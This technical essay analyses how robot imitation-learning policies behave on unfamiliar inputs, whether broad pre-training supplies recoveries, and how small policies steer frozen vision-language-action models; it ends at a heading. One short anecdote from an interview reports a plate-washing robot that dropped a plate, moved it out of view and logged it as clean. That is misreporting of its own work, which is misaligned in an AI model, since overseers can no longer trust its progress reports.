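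Whether the constant is a safe choice depends on what the network learned to predict. In one test on small photographs in ten classes, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. For a network trained to predict the points for each option, the constant is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, and this network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never the right label, almost never abstained. A cloned robot policy is more like the ordinary classifier, because human demonstrations rarely show the robot stopping to wait for help.

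None of the eight datasets involved a robot task, and Kang and colleagues left imitation learning to future work. If the same thing happened in a robot policy trained with a squared-error loss, the policy would output the average demonstrated action on a very unfamiliar image. If its actions are small movements, those for reaching out and coming back would largely cancel in the average, and the arm would creep or stop. If its actions are target joint angles, the average is a posture somewhere in the middle of the demonstrations, and the arm would move there and stay.

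### Replaying a demonstration

A diffusion policy on a real robot arm behaved differently. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup. The cup was in a different place in each one, and these places were spread evenly over the table except for an empty square in the middle. One camera covered the whole scene and another was mounted on the robot's wrist.

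They then put the cup between the demonstrated places, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. In every case, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of the 30 demonstrated motions. If it had learned a general relation between the cup's position and the arm's movement, it should have blended neighbouring demonstrations when the cup stood between them, and the animal pictures should have produced erratic movements.

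To measure this, He and colleagues defined a similarity score,

$$\mathcal{S} = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)}, \tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)}, \tau^{(2)})}$$

where $\tau^{(r)}$ is the motion the policy produced, $\tau^{(1)}$ and $\tau^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest demonstrations, and $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two motions. An exact replay scores 1 and a motion halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. Suppose the two closest demonstrations are 10 centimetres apart. A motion 1 centimetre from the closest one then scores 0.9, and a wild motion 30 centimetres from it scores −2. The scores stayed close to 1, even with distracting objects in the scene, which is strong evidence against literally random movement.

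The score only measures whether the policy repeats a demonstration, so a perfect replay of the wrong one also gets 1. The score also depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. If the two closest demonstrations were 1 centimetre apart, the motion that scored 0.9 would score 0. Replays are easy to recognise among thirty well-separated demonstrations, but the same score would be harder to interpret for a large dataset of similar motions.

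In seven altered scenes where the cup stood in a place from the training data, the policy recalled the right demonstration five times and a wrong one twice. He and colleagues also report that altered images seemed to trigger one or two default motions. But if the cup was in the same place each time, a policy that correctly ignored the distractions would also repeat the same motion. The two wrong recalls are better evidence for a default motion, but they are few. The animal pictures replaced only the fixed camera's image, so the wrist camera may still have provided useful information.

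The replays are less surprising given that diffusion policies typically have more than 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations. In a toy experiment, He and colleagues trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on a star-shaped outline. It learned to return roughly the same points when trained on 20 examples, and learned the whole outline when trained on 100,000. Memorisation could also be partial. A network trained on a few points from an ellipse still filled in stretches where the examples lay close together.

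Stopping training early, a standard remedy for memorising, didn't help. When its error on held-out demonstrations was lowest, the policy still couldn't accurately reproduce its training demonstrations.

He and colleagues also built a policy that really is a lookup table. It compares the current observation with every stored frame, finds the closest one and replays the motion that followed. With the cup in demonstrated places, both this policy and the diffusion policy succeeded every time on the real robot, but the lookup table chose a motion in about 0.009 seconds and the diffusion policy took 2.65. This shows that looking up a demonstration is enough for this task, though it doesn't prove that the diffusion policy works in the same way.

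Harder tasks seem to need more than memorisation. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour policy on the simulated tool-hanging task, which demands very precise movements. It succeeded at most 12% of the time, while their flow-matching policies reached nearly 80%. This isn't an entirely fair test of the lookup-table account, because the nearest-neighbour policy blended the actions of five neighbours, whereas He and colleagues' version replays a single demonstration chosen by a trained image encoder. Still, memorisation is a more convincing explanation for 30 cup grasps than for fitting a tool onto a hook. He and colleagues expect policies trained on much more data to generalise better.

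### Plausible actions slightly off the path

A robot that drifts during a task usually meets inputs less extreme than a picture of a cat, such as a view of its gripper a centimetre from where any demonstrator had it. Pan and colleagues studied such states by comparing flow-matching policies with regression policies, which output a single action and are trained to minimise squared error. When both used the same network, they did about equally well on most of 28 benchmarks. The flow-matching policies had a clear advantage only on a few tasks that need high precision.

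The error on held-out demonstrations didn't explain that advantage on the tool-hanging task. The table gives results for three types of network. The flow-matching policies took nine steps from noise to action.

| Network in Pan and colleagues' test | Regression: held-out error | Regression: success | Flow matching: held-out error | Flow matching: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-UNet | 0.063 | 54% | 0.053 | 58% |
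| Chi-Transformer | 0.084 | 18% | 0.089 | 68% |
| Sudeep-DiT | 0.063 | 20% | 0.080 | 76% |

With the Sudeep-DiT network, the flow-matching policy predicted the demonstrators' actions less accurately and succeeded almost four times as often. Pan and colleagues therefore looked at what the policies do in states slightly away from the demonstrations. They added random noise to an expert's action and executed it in the simulator, so that the new state was one the robot could actually reach, and recorded the policy's next action $a$ there. Then they found the training states nearest to the new one, put the expert's actions from those states into the columns of a matrix $A$, and computed

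$$\min_{c} \|a - Ac\|_2$$

This is the distance from the policy's action to the nearest weighted combination of the experts' actions. If the experts' neighbouring actions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a policy that outputs (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) is at a distance of 0.1, because no combination of those two actions moves in the third direction. Pan and colleagues call a short distance "manifold adherence". The manifold is the small region of possible actions that the experts' actions occupy.

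Averaged over 32 states and the three networks, regression scored 0.058 with human demonstrations. Flow-matching policies scored lower, meaning their actions stayed closer to what experts do nearby. Pan and colleagues designed a two-step policy to isolate the cause, and it also scored lower than regression. It guesses an action, then feeds that guess back into the network for correction. During training, the correcting step receives demonstrated actions with a little noise added, so it learns to correct imperfect guesses. A similar two-step policy trained without the noise scored 0.057, hardly better than regression.

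Success rates followed a similar pattern in a separate comparison using the Chi-UNet network. Regression succeeded 46% of the time, the nine-step flow-matching policy 66%, the two-step policy trained with noise 74%, and the two-step policy trained without noise 33%. The best policy uses no randomness when it runs, so its advantage can't come from sampling different actions. It seems to come from refining an action that is already roughly right.

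Manifold adherence is a fairly loose measure, though. The weights $c$ can be negative, so in the example above the action (−1, 0, 0), the exact opposite of what one neighbouring expert did, gets a perfect score. An action of all zeros does too. If the policy expresses actions relative to their average in the dataset, as is common, all zeros is the average action, which is what we would expect for a very unfamiliar input, given Kang and colleagues' pattern. A low value therefore shows that an action resembles expert actions in its general form, but not whether it suits the situation.

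Pan and colleagues don't know why flow-matching policies stay closer to the experts' actions than regression does, since regression should also learn where those actions lie. *When Scores Learn Geometry*, a theoretical paper on diffusion models, suggests part of an answer. It finds that a model can learn less accurately and still produce outputs in the right region than it can if it must also produce them with the right probabilities. When the remaining noise has a small size $\sigma$, the information about the region is stronger than the information about the probabilities by a factor of order $1/\sigma^2$, which is 10,000 for $\sigma = 0.01$. A model can therefore make fairly large errors and still produce well-formed outputs, though in the wrong proportions. A similar imbalance could explain why a policy in an unfamiliar scene still reaches and grasps smoothly but in the wrong place, although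 the theory doesn't cover robots or unfamiliar images.

### When half the demonstrations go left

Suppose the cup is on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. The gripper moves towards it, and the action is −1 for left and +1 for right. Then someone covers the camera, so the image no longer shows where the cup is. None of the studies above included this test, but their results suggest what different policies would do.

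A regression policy that can extract no information from the image outputs the average, 0. The gripper doesn't move to either side, the next image is just as uninformative, and the policy stalls. If a poor image still made the right side 75% likely, the output would be 0.5, a half-sized movement to the right that no demonstrator made.

A flow-matching policy that ignores the observation but still processes noise normally would turn each draw of noise into −1 or +1, as in the earlier example. It makes a full movement to one side, chosen at random. If it draws new noise for every chunk and nothing else changes, it may go left in one chunk and right in the next. The chance that ten chunks in a row all go the same way is 1 in 512. A policy that has memorised its demonstrations might instead replay the same leftward motion whatever the noise.

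If the cup is equally likely to be on either side, the stalling policy has a squared error of 1 on every attempt. The other two have an error of 0 when they move to the correct side and 4 when they don't, which averages 2. Stalling has the lowest average error of the three, but it never reaches the cup. Picking a side or replaying the leftward motion reaches it half the time.

A flow-matching policy could also output noise. Suppose a strange image disrupted the whole network so that it always returned the best constant velocity. This is the average action minus the average noise, and here it equals 0. The policy would then output its initial noise unchanged, and the arm would shake over a chunk of 50 actions. He and colleagues' results are evidence against this for their diffusion policy, whose motions followed the demonstrations closely. One possible reason is that the initial noise looks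 the same as in training even when the image doesn't.

Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from a flow-matching policy at moments where two actions looked equally good, such as when the robot could push a T-shaped block around from either side. All the samples went to the same side, which casts doubt on the idea that the noise picks the side. On the tool-hanging task, the policy succeeded 80% of the time with fresh noise, 78% with the noise fixed at zero and 76% when it executed the average of 64 samples. If the samples had been split between two different movements, averaging them should have lowered the success rate much more.

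Pan and colleagues' explanation is that high-dimensional observations almost never repeat. Two demonstrators may face the same choice, but their images and joint angles differ slightly, and the network can learn to use those differences to switch from one movement to the other. To measure how sharply policies switch, Pan and colleagues gave the robot small random nudges in the 100 most ambiguous states of each task and divided the size of the change in the next action by the size of the nudge. In a simulated kitchen, where demonstrators did the subtasks in different orders, the largest change was on average about 14 times the nudge for regression and 12 times for flow matching. For the T-shaped block, the ratios were 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow matching.

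A slightly unfamiliar scene could therefore send the arm left because of a shadow and right once the shadow moves. An observer would call that random, but the same image would give the same side on every draw, so drawing several actions and checking whether they agree wouldn't reveal the problem. (Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs come up later.)

When the image tells the policy nothing, stalling, choosing a side by chance and replaying one motion all amount to

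$$\pi(a \mid o) \approx q(a)$$

for some distribution $q$ over actions that doesn't depend on where the cup is. In the stalling policy, $q$ puts all its weight on the average action. In the flow-matching policy it is the mix of actions in the demonstrations, and in the memorising policy it is a single demonstrated motion. "Nearly random" is a fair description of how the action relates to the situation, but a misleading description of the movement itself, which can be smooth, complete and identical on every attempt.

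Repeated pushes in one direction carry a robot further than random jitter does, as in the one-variable example earlier. A smooth but wrong movement is also harder for a bystander to notice in time than shaking or stopping.

### Copying the last movement

An unfamiliar observation usually has some familiar parts. When the cup tips over, the images change, but the joint angles and the arm's recent movements still match those at that point in the 50 demonstrations. A policy that relies mostly on joint angles and recent movements will carry on as though the cup were still standing.

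Training can favour such a policy. Suppose every demonstration has 100 steps, in which the arm waits for 20, moves steadily for 60 and holds still for the last 20. A policy that repeats its previous action is wrong only twice, when the arm should start and when it should stop. A policy that decides from the image when to move, but misreads 3% of the frames, is wrong about three times, so it looks worse on held-out demonstrations. On the robot, however, the copying policy never starts the arm, because its previous action was to stay still, and it keeps the arm moving indefinitely if something else starts it.

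Researchers call this causal confusion. The policy has learned to rely on something that accompanies the right action in the demonstrations but isn't the reason for it. Spencer and colleagues' self-driving car, which keeps braking because it has just braked, has the same problem.

Joint angles can mislead a policy in a similar way. In all 50 cup demonstrations, the gripper lifted right after closing near the table. The arm's posture at that moment is the same whether or not the gripper holds a cup, so a policy that relies mainly on posture will lift an empty gripper to the usual height. This would explain the smooth but pointless movement better than randomness does, although other mistakes could also produce it.

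Results from the lookup table of He and colleagues hint at how much the arm's own position can matter. The table can flag an observation as too unlike anything in its memory. One version used only images, and another also used the gripper's position and orientation. At the same threshold, the image-only version flagged all seven altered scenes as unfamiliar, while the other version treated two of them as familiar. The gripper's position was the only input unaffected by the altered lighting and added objects, so including it could make a changed scene look more like the training data. With only seven scenes, the size of the effect is uncertain.

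Some tasks depend on the past, so removing it from the input isn't a general solution. *Heed* (2026), which describes a robot policy with a written memory, gives the example of boiling eggs, which look the same in the pot whether they are soft-boiled or hard-boiled. History causes trouble when it predicts the demonstrator's next action so well that the network has little to gain from using the rest of the scene.

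*Heed* cites earlier studies which found that vision-language-action models similarly follow the scene more than the instruction, and that they keep doing the old task when someone changes the instruction partway through. Its own measurements on GR00T N1.7, a model of this type from NVIDIA, support those findings. If a person says "put the cup down" while such a robot is lifting it, the robot may well finish lifting because the image still shows an arm in the middle of a lift.

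## Why might broad pre-training give a robot a way back?

Broad robot data may include examples of what to do with a toppled cup even though the 50 narrow demonstrations don't, so researchers hope pre-training can help the robot recover in such situations.

Black and colleagues argue in the π0 paper that people who record clean demonstrations rarely make mistakes, so a policy trained only on those demonstrations has few corrections to learn from. Broad data include both mistakes and the movements that correct them, but they are messier, and a policy trained only on them picks up the messiness. They therefore expect training on the broad data first and the clean data second to produce a policy that acts like the clean demonstrations when it can and draws on the broad data when something goes wrong.

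They introduce this reasoning twice with the word "intuitively", and in their experiments they measure progress on tasks, not recoveries. In the π0 announcement, Black and colleagues add that training on diverse data let a laundry-folding robot recover when people interfered with it. They give no comparison for those recoveries. The laundry data could also explain them, since crumpled clothes can start in almost any shape.

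### Does Physical Intelligence still argue this?

Physical Intelligence still believes that messy data make a policy more robust, but it no longer relies on pre-training alone to deal with mistakes. It kept the two training stages in *π0.5* (2025), where the second stage uses the data most relevant to the robot's job. In *π*0.6* (2025), the company said that vision-language-action models that learn only from demonstrations are unreliable because their errors compound.

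The company's existing model, π0.6, had broad pre-training. To improve it, the company had experts take over whenever the robot made a mistake and demonstrate the correction. The robot also practised on its own, while a second network estimated which actions had brought it closer to finishing the task. On some of the hardest tasks, this training on the robot's own experience more than doubled its successes per hour.

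π0.7 brought back the original idea in a modified form. Ai and colleagues included failed attempts, poor demonstrations and recordings of earlier models in its training data. They write that such data add variety to the states in a task and make the policy more robust. But simply merging everything risks a policy that averages good and bad ways of doing the task. People therefore rated the recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake, and these labels became part of the model's prompt. When the robot runs, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

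To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained models with and without them on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry-folding data. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse recordings, whereas it could decline without them. This is good evidence that a policy can benefit from lower-quality data, though the improvement in folding may not have come from better recoveries.

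Some of the company's customers have reported on recovery more directly. In a post by Physical Intelligence (2026), the warehouse robotics company Ultra writes that π0.6 "uses more intelligent strategies to recover" in unusual cases, but gives no figures. Weave, whose robot folds laundry, counted how often it missed two or more grasps in a row. Adding Weave's own recordings to the pre-training data cut this by 42%. A second miss straight after a first is a failure to recover, but fewer first misses would also lower the count. The added data came from Weave's own laundry task, so the result doesn't show that data from other tasks help.

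The benefit of pre-training in general is much clearer. For *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 on household tasks such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a vision-language model fine-tuned without the robot pre-training succeeded at none of the tasks. The model without robot pre-training completed only 9% of each task on average, so it probably failed long before recovery could have made a difference.

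Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) advises developers to collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to decide what to record next. Developers would need this loop less if pre-training reliably supplied the corrections missing from the demonstrations.

### What the argument needs

For the toppled cup, the argument depends on four premises:

1. The broad data contain toppled cups, or something similar enough.
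2. The operators in those recordings do something useful about them.
3. Fine-tuning on 50 upright cups preserves what the policy learned from them.
4. The policy produces the correction when the cup has fallen, and the correction suits the robot's current task.

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all four would hold only 41% of the time.

The first premise is weaker than the datasets' size suggests. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), robot datasets consist mostly of successes, which limits how many error states a policy is trained on. Recording recoveries on purpose is laborious because someone has to set up the failure, check that it is valid, steer the robot through the correction and reset the hardware (*EgoRecovery*, 2026). In the same paper, filming people doing the recovery with their own hands yielded about ten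 times as many usable examples per hour.

Thousands of hours of ordinary recordings will still contain accidents. A cup on its side looks much the same whether an operator or a policy knocked it over, so an operator's accident can be useful to a policy. But some errors are peculiar to one policy. A robot might close its gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup, open it and repeat the same motion, which a human operator would hardly ever do. Mistakes depend so closely on the policy that, according to *RaC* (2025), collecting corrections without running it is unlikely to work well. Ai and colleagues' recordings of earlier models may help if new models make some of the same mistakes.

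Even a targeted search of broad pre-training data can leave it unclear what the data cover. After π0.7 made a reasonable attempt at using an air fryer, Ai and colleagues searched at length for where it had learned this. They found two of their own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related open-source data. They think images and text from the web probably contributed as well.

The second premise can fail even if the data contain many toppled cups. *Learning from Failure* (2026) examined 37 failed attempts and judged that in 8 of them the scene had changed too much for the robot to complete the task. If the cup breaks or rolls off the table, there may be no useful correction to learn.

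*RaC* divides a correction into two parts, returning to a familiar state and then making progress on the task, and has operators always demonstrate both. For the cup, the parts are standing it up and then grasping it. A recording that stops once the cup is upright shows only the first part, although the 50 narrow demonstrations could supply the second.

Behaviour cloning from a recording of someone knocking a cup over and standing it up again teaches a policy to copy the mistake as well as the recovery. Sufficiently precise labels can separate the two, but if one labelled segment contains both, asking the policy for "no mistakes" could also steer it away from the recovery. Labels for whole attempts are even less precise. *LEAF* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 and another policy on successful and failed attempts, with the outcome added to each instruction, and then used the success label in the instructions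 when running the robot. This didn't improve recovery, though the experiment couldn't show why.

### An idealised case: training on both datasets at once

The third premise is easier to assess after looking at a case in which the fallback does work. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the π0 paper. Suppose engineers train one policy on the narrow and broad data together, with unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly. Let $p_N(s)$ and $p_B(s)$ be the densities of state $s$ in the narrow and broad data, and let $\pi_N(a \mid s)$ and $\pi_B(a \mid s)$ describe what the operators did there. If a fraction $w$ of the training examples are narrow, state $s$ and action $a$ occur together with density

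$$w\,p_N(s)\,\pi_N(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,p_B(s)\,\pi_B(a \mid s)$$

A perfectly fitted policy takes each action as often as it accompanies that state in the data. Dividing by the total density of $s$ gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \lambda(s)\,\pi_N(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\lambda(s)\bigr)\,\pi_B(a \mid s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \frac{w\,p_N(s)}{w\,p_N(s) + (1-w)\,p_B(s)}$$

With equal weights ($w = 0.5$), a toppled cup might have a density of 0.001 in the narrow data and 0.1 in the broad data. Then $\lambda = 0.001/0.101$, or about 1%, so about 99% of the policy's actions follow the broad data. For an upright cup in its usual place, the densities might be 10 and 0.1 (unlike probabilities, densities can exceed 1), so about 99% of the actions follow the narrow data. The policy's behaviour changes without a separate part to detect the fall, because most of its actions follow whichever dataset covers the current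 state more densely.

The result depends on the mix of broad and narrow data. If 99% of the training examples are narrow, only about half of the actions for the toppled cup follow the broad data. For a given mix, only the ratio of the densities matters, so densities of 0.000000001 and 0.0000001 give the same 99% result, although a real dataset might then contain no toppled cup.

The policy's input includes the instruction as well as the state, so the densities should be defined over pairs of states and instructions. If "pick up the blue cup" occurs only in the narrow data, the broad density for a toppled cup with that instruction is zero. In the formula, $\lambda$ is then 1 wherever the narrow density is above zero, and the broad data contribute nothing. A real policy can use the broad data here only if the network generalises from toppled cups that came with other instructions.

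### Why fine-tuning on narrow data is different

π0's recipe trains on the broad data first and then on the task data, so the formula doesn't apply to the final policy. If the narrow data contain no toppled cups, fine-tuning on them alone puts no direct constraint on what the policy does with one, as in ordinary behaviour cloning. In the mixture, the broad examples penalised the policy for forgetting what to do, but now that penalty is gone. Setting $w = 1$ in the formula for $\lambda$ shows the same thing. The result is 1 in every state the narrow data cover and 0/0, which is undefined, everywhere else.

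Pre-training still matters because it provides the weights from which fine-tuning starts. What survives depends on how far those weights move and on how much the unfamiliar state has in common with the familiar ones. Consider a tiny policy that outputs how many centimetres the gripper should move sideways:

$$a = \theta_1 f_1 + \theta_2 f_2$$

The features $(f_1, f_2)$ are $(1, 0)$ for an upright cup and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a toppled one. Suppose that pre-training gives them weights of 2 and 11, so the gripper moves 2 centimetres for the upright cup and 10 for the toppled one, and that both movements are correct for the broad data.

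The new task requires a movement of 5 centimetres for the upright cup. Gradient descent raises $\theta_1$ to 5 and leaves $\theta_2$ unchanged, because $f_2$ is zero in all the narrow data. The fine-tuning loss falls to zero, but the movement for the toppled cup changes from 10 to 11.8 centimetres, an error about as large as the one that knocked the cup over. If the two situations had no features in common, the movement for the toppled cup would have stayed at 10. Real situations usually share many features. Just after the cup falls, for example, the arm's posture still matches the demonstrations.

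The example shows that a policy can reach a low fine-tuning loss whether or not it forgets its recoveries. Whether real policies forget them is a question for experiments. Engineers can restore the missing penalty by mixing some broad data into the fine-tuning. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 without any task-specific fine-tuning, so the mixture formula describes π0.7 better than it describes a fine-tuned π0.

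### The right moment and the right task

*Sergey Levine*, The Peterman Post's interview with a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, describes a successful recovery. In late 2024, a laundry robot took two shirts out of the hamper at once, and Levine assumed the attempt was over. The robot put both on the table, disentangled them, put one back and folded the other. Levine says the behaviour could later be traced to "some piece of training data". He doesn't say whether this was broad data or laundry data, so the example supports the idea that robots can learn to recover more than the idea that broad pre-training helps them do it.

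Two of Levine's other examples went less well. A robot running π0.5 was supposed to put away kitchen utensils but couldn't open the drawer, so it changed its plan and started putting them in the oven next to it. Another robot, which was washing plates and keeping a written record of its progress, dropped a plate, drove to where the plate was out of view, and recorded it as clean. He says using common sense to fix such mistakes is a step still to come.

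A policy can also make recovery movements it doesn't need. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) trained diffusion policies on human corrections and counted recovery-like movements in successful attempts where nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on corrections made after an error often made such movements, while those trained on interventions made before the error did so less in every setting. This suggests that adding recoveries to the data can have a drawback. For example, a robot loading a dishwasher might waste time standing up cups that were lying down on purpose.

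Even a well-timed correction can be wrong for the task. π0's pre-training data includes "bussing", or clearing a table, in which the robot puts cups and other dishes in a bin. In that task, it makes sense to pick up a toppled cup as it lies and drop it in the bin. Suppose 90% of the toppled cups in the broad data come from such recordings. In the mixture example, if the policy ignores the instruction, about 89% of its actions would then move the cup towards the bin, even if the robot was supposed to hand it to someone.

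The instruction should prevent this, but vision-language-action models often act on what the scene suggests instead. Ai and colleagues tested this by telling robots to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the opposite of what the training data showed. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6, so the problem seems to be shrinking. However, better instruction-following may also make it harder for a policy to use recoveries recorded under other instructions. To stand the cup up, the policy has to use a movement it learned in another task without pursuing that task's goal.

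### Three ways to build a fallback

"Fallback" can refer to quite different systems, which don't all depend on the same premises. π0's recipe uses one network for everything, so the recovery behavior learned in pre-training has to remain after fine-tuning changes the weights. This kind of fallback therefore depends on all four premises.

Tang and colleagues instead leave the pre-trained policy's weights unchanged and train a small second policy to steer it. Fine-tuning can't erase the large policy's recoveries, because there is none. But the small policy still sends steering signals after the cup has fallen, and it may never have seen a toppled cup. The system recovers only if those signals are harmless or the large policy produces a suitable action despite them. (The next section covers their experiments.)

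Engineers can also build an explicit switch that hands control to another program or a person when a detector finds that something has gone wrong. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures while the robot is working and can then request human help. The robot can return to an earlier point in its movement while the person resets the scene. In the toppled cup example, the person can stand the cup up, so the broad data doesn't have to contain a recovery. This only works if the system detects the fall and someone is available to help.

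Many deployed robots combine these designs, which makes their success hard to interpret. Ultra's robot packed orders with π0.6 for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people stepping in when the model had trouble. That figure includes the time when nothing went wrong. Testing whether broad pre-training helps the robot recover would require counting how often it corrected its own mistakes before anyone intervened, then comparing that with a policy trained on the same task data but without broad pre-training.

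## Does a frozen pre-trained policy catch the errors of a small policy that steers it?

A frozen pre-trained policy may catch the errors of a small policy that steers it, but experiments so far haven't measured this. The most direct claim comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained small policies to steer a frozen VLA on six real tasks and raised its success rate by 60 percentage points on average. They saw the combined system recover from mistakes, but they don't report how many times it did, and the gain has other plausible explanations.

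### Choosing the noise instead of the action

A flow-matching policy's action depends only on the observation and the initial noise. Choosing the noise therefore changes the action without changing any weights. Write the frozen policy as a function $\mu$:

$$a_1 = \mu(a_0, o)$$

Normally $a_0$ is a random draw. In a steered system, a small second network receives the observation and outputs $a_0$ instead.

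The idea is older than VLAs. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on successful attempts at many tasks to turn random noise into useful actions. Random noise fed to this network tends to make a robot arm reach for one of the objects in front of it. They then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to train a second network to choose the noise for a new task. The method assumes that the new task partly resembles the old ones. For example, if the task is to put a bottle in a tray, the earlier data should include picking things up.

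Singh and colleagues deliberately made the mapping invertible, so every possible action has some noise that produces it. This lets the second network learn movements that the earlier data lack, but it also means that some noise produces actions that aren't sensible. At most, the mapping can make ordinary noise usually produce sensible actions.

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) did the same with diffusion and flow-matching policies. Its method, DSRL, treats the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment. The small policy outputs noise, the frozen policy turns it into a movement, and the reward depends on how the attempt ends. On a real robot, DSRL raised π0's success at turning on a toaster from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20 after 80 practice attempts. It also raised the success of a policy trained on 10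 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl from 2 of 10 trials to 9 of 10 after about 40 attempts.

A full noise chunk for π0 has 1,600 numbers, 32 for each of 50 steps. To make learning easier, DSRL chooses 32 numbers and repeats them at every step. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) points out that this differs from pre-training, where the noise at each step was independent. DSRL's success shows that π0 tolerates at least some unusual noise.

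### Running the flow backwards

DSRL finds good noise by trial and error, which takes a long time if the frozen policy almost never succeeds. Tang and colleagues compute it instead. Their method, Flow Reversal Steering, starts from a rough action, such as "move left", and runs the steps of the flow in reverse:

$$a_{t-h} = a_t - h\, v_\theta(a_t, t \mid o), \qquad t = 1, 1-h, \dots, h$$

The result is a noise chunk. Running the flow forwards from it would return exactly the same action if the steps were infinitely small, but ten steps give a different action, usually one closer to the action the VLA would have produced on its own.

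A one-number example shows why. Suppose that in some scene the VLA moves the gripper sideways by a normally distributed distance with mean $m = 2$ centimetres and standard deviation $s = 0.5$. The ideal velocity is then

$$v(a,t) = m + \frac{t s^2 - (1-t)}{t^2 s^2 + (1-t)^2}\,(a - t m)$$

Someone asks for a movement of 4 centimetres. Ten reverse steps give a noise value of about 3.4, and ten forward steps turn that into a movement of about 3.5 centimetres, which is between the requested movement and the VLA's usual one. With 100 steps each way, the noise value is 3.9 and the movement is 3.9 centimetres. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in recorded robot data. Actions that were unusual for the VLA needed larger noise, and using more steps reproduced them more accurately but made the noise even larger.

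In the real-robot experiments, the rough actions came from a person pressing direction keys, at most 40 times per attempt. In simulation, they came from a vision-language model that received a camera image. Both the person and the model could hand control back to the VLA for delicate work such as grasping. On 62 tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark that the frozen π0.5 usually failed, steering by the vision-language model raised the success rate from 4.5% to 11.1%. The rate reached 33.7% when an expert policy supplied precise actions instead.

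### Cloning the noise

Steering every attempt by hand is tedious, so Tang and colleagues saved the observations and noises from successful steered attempts and trained a small policy to predict the noises from the observations. This is behaviour cloning with noise instead of actions as the target. For comparison, they trained ordinary behaviour-cloning policies on the robot actions from the same attempts.

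Tang and colleagues tested 15 LIBERO tasks in simulation, with 50 trials each, after training on an average of 18 successful attempts per task. They chose tasks on which live steering had already improved performance by at least 10 points, so the VLA could clearly make the necessary movements. The noise-cloning policy matched the live steering it had learned from and outperformed the ordinary clone. The ordinary clone still worked to some extent, which they attribute to LIBERO's scenes varying so little that memorised motions can succeed. In a broader test on 89 tasks, they recovered noises from existing demonstrations, and cloning those noises raised the success rate from 30% to 40%.

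The real-robot results were more striking. For each of six tasks, Tang and colleagues trained the small policy on 10 successful steered attempts and then ran 20 trials. Success rates rose by an average of 60 percentage points over the frozen VLA, while the ordinary clones failed completely. On the hardest task, hanging up a towel, success rose from 5% to 50%, and then to 80% after a short stage of reinforcement learning. With 20 trials, the 95% interval is about 30% to 70% for the 50% result and about 58% to 92% for the 80% result, so the initial improvement is clear but the gain from reinforcement learning is less certain.

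The reinforcement learning consisted of two rounds of 10 practice attempts, with an update after each. During this stage, the small policy learned from the consequences of its own mistakes, much as in DAgger. It may therefore have made fewer mistakes, so the rise to 80% is poor evidence that the VLA was catching them.

### Could the gain come from something other than recovery?

Tang and colleagues report that the noise-cloning policy was "often able to recover" after a mistake took it into states unlike its own training data. They "posit" that the small policy may output bad noise in such states, but that the VLA still turns it into a reasonable action. They report neither how often the robot entered unfamiliar states nor how often it got back, so the main evidence is the comparison with ordinary cloning on the real robot. The two kinds of policy differed in several ways:

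| Tang and colleagues' real-robot policies | Noise cloning | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Output for each chunk | 120 noise values | 120 action values |
| How it produces the output | One direct prediction | Flow matching |
| Training steps | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| Joint positions as input | No | Yes |

These differences don't obviously favour noise cloning. The ordinary clone trained for four times as long and received more information. Tang and colleagues also tried an ordinary clone with a simpler output and the same number of training steps as the noise-cloning policy, but it failed too. Both ordinary clones could learn an easier pick-and-place task, so the code apparently worked. The joint positions are a more plausible explanation for the failure. Tang and colleagues found them important for the ordinary clone, but with only 10 attempts to learn from, a network could easily learn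 to rely on the arm's posture and ignore the scene.

A more basic problem is that the two policies had to learn very different things. The ordinary clone had to learn from at most 400 training examples how to move seven joints and a gripper precisely enough to grasp objects. The noise-cloning policy only had to learn to steer the VLA towards the right object, because the VLA could already grasp.

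That could explain the whole gain without a single recovery. An attempt lasts at most 40 chunks. Suppose the ordinary clone gets each chunk right 90% of the time, the noise-cloning policy gets it right 99% of the time, and any wrong chunk ruins the attempt. Their success rates are then

$$0.90^{40} \approx 1.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{40} \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose instead that the noise-cloning policy is also wrong 10% of the time, but the system recovers from nine out of ten mistakes. Each chunk again has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, so the success rate is again 67%. Success rates alone can't distinguish fewer mistakes from more recoveries. (The experiment that could do so comes up later.)

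Even the recoveries that Tang and colleagues saw may not have come from the VLA. The training data were recordings of 10 successful attempts in which a person steered the robot live and could correct the gripper when it drifted. The recordings may include such corrections, and the small policy could have learned from them directly. The ordinary clones were trained on the same recordings, but they may have been too inaccurate to benefit.

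### Why bad noise might do little harm

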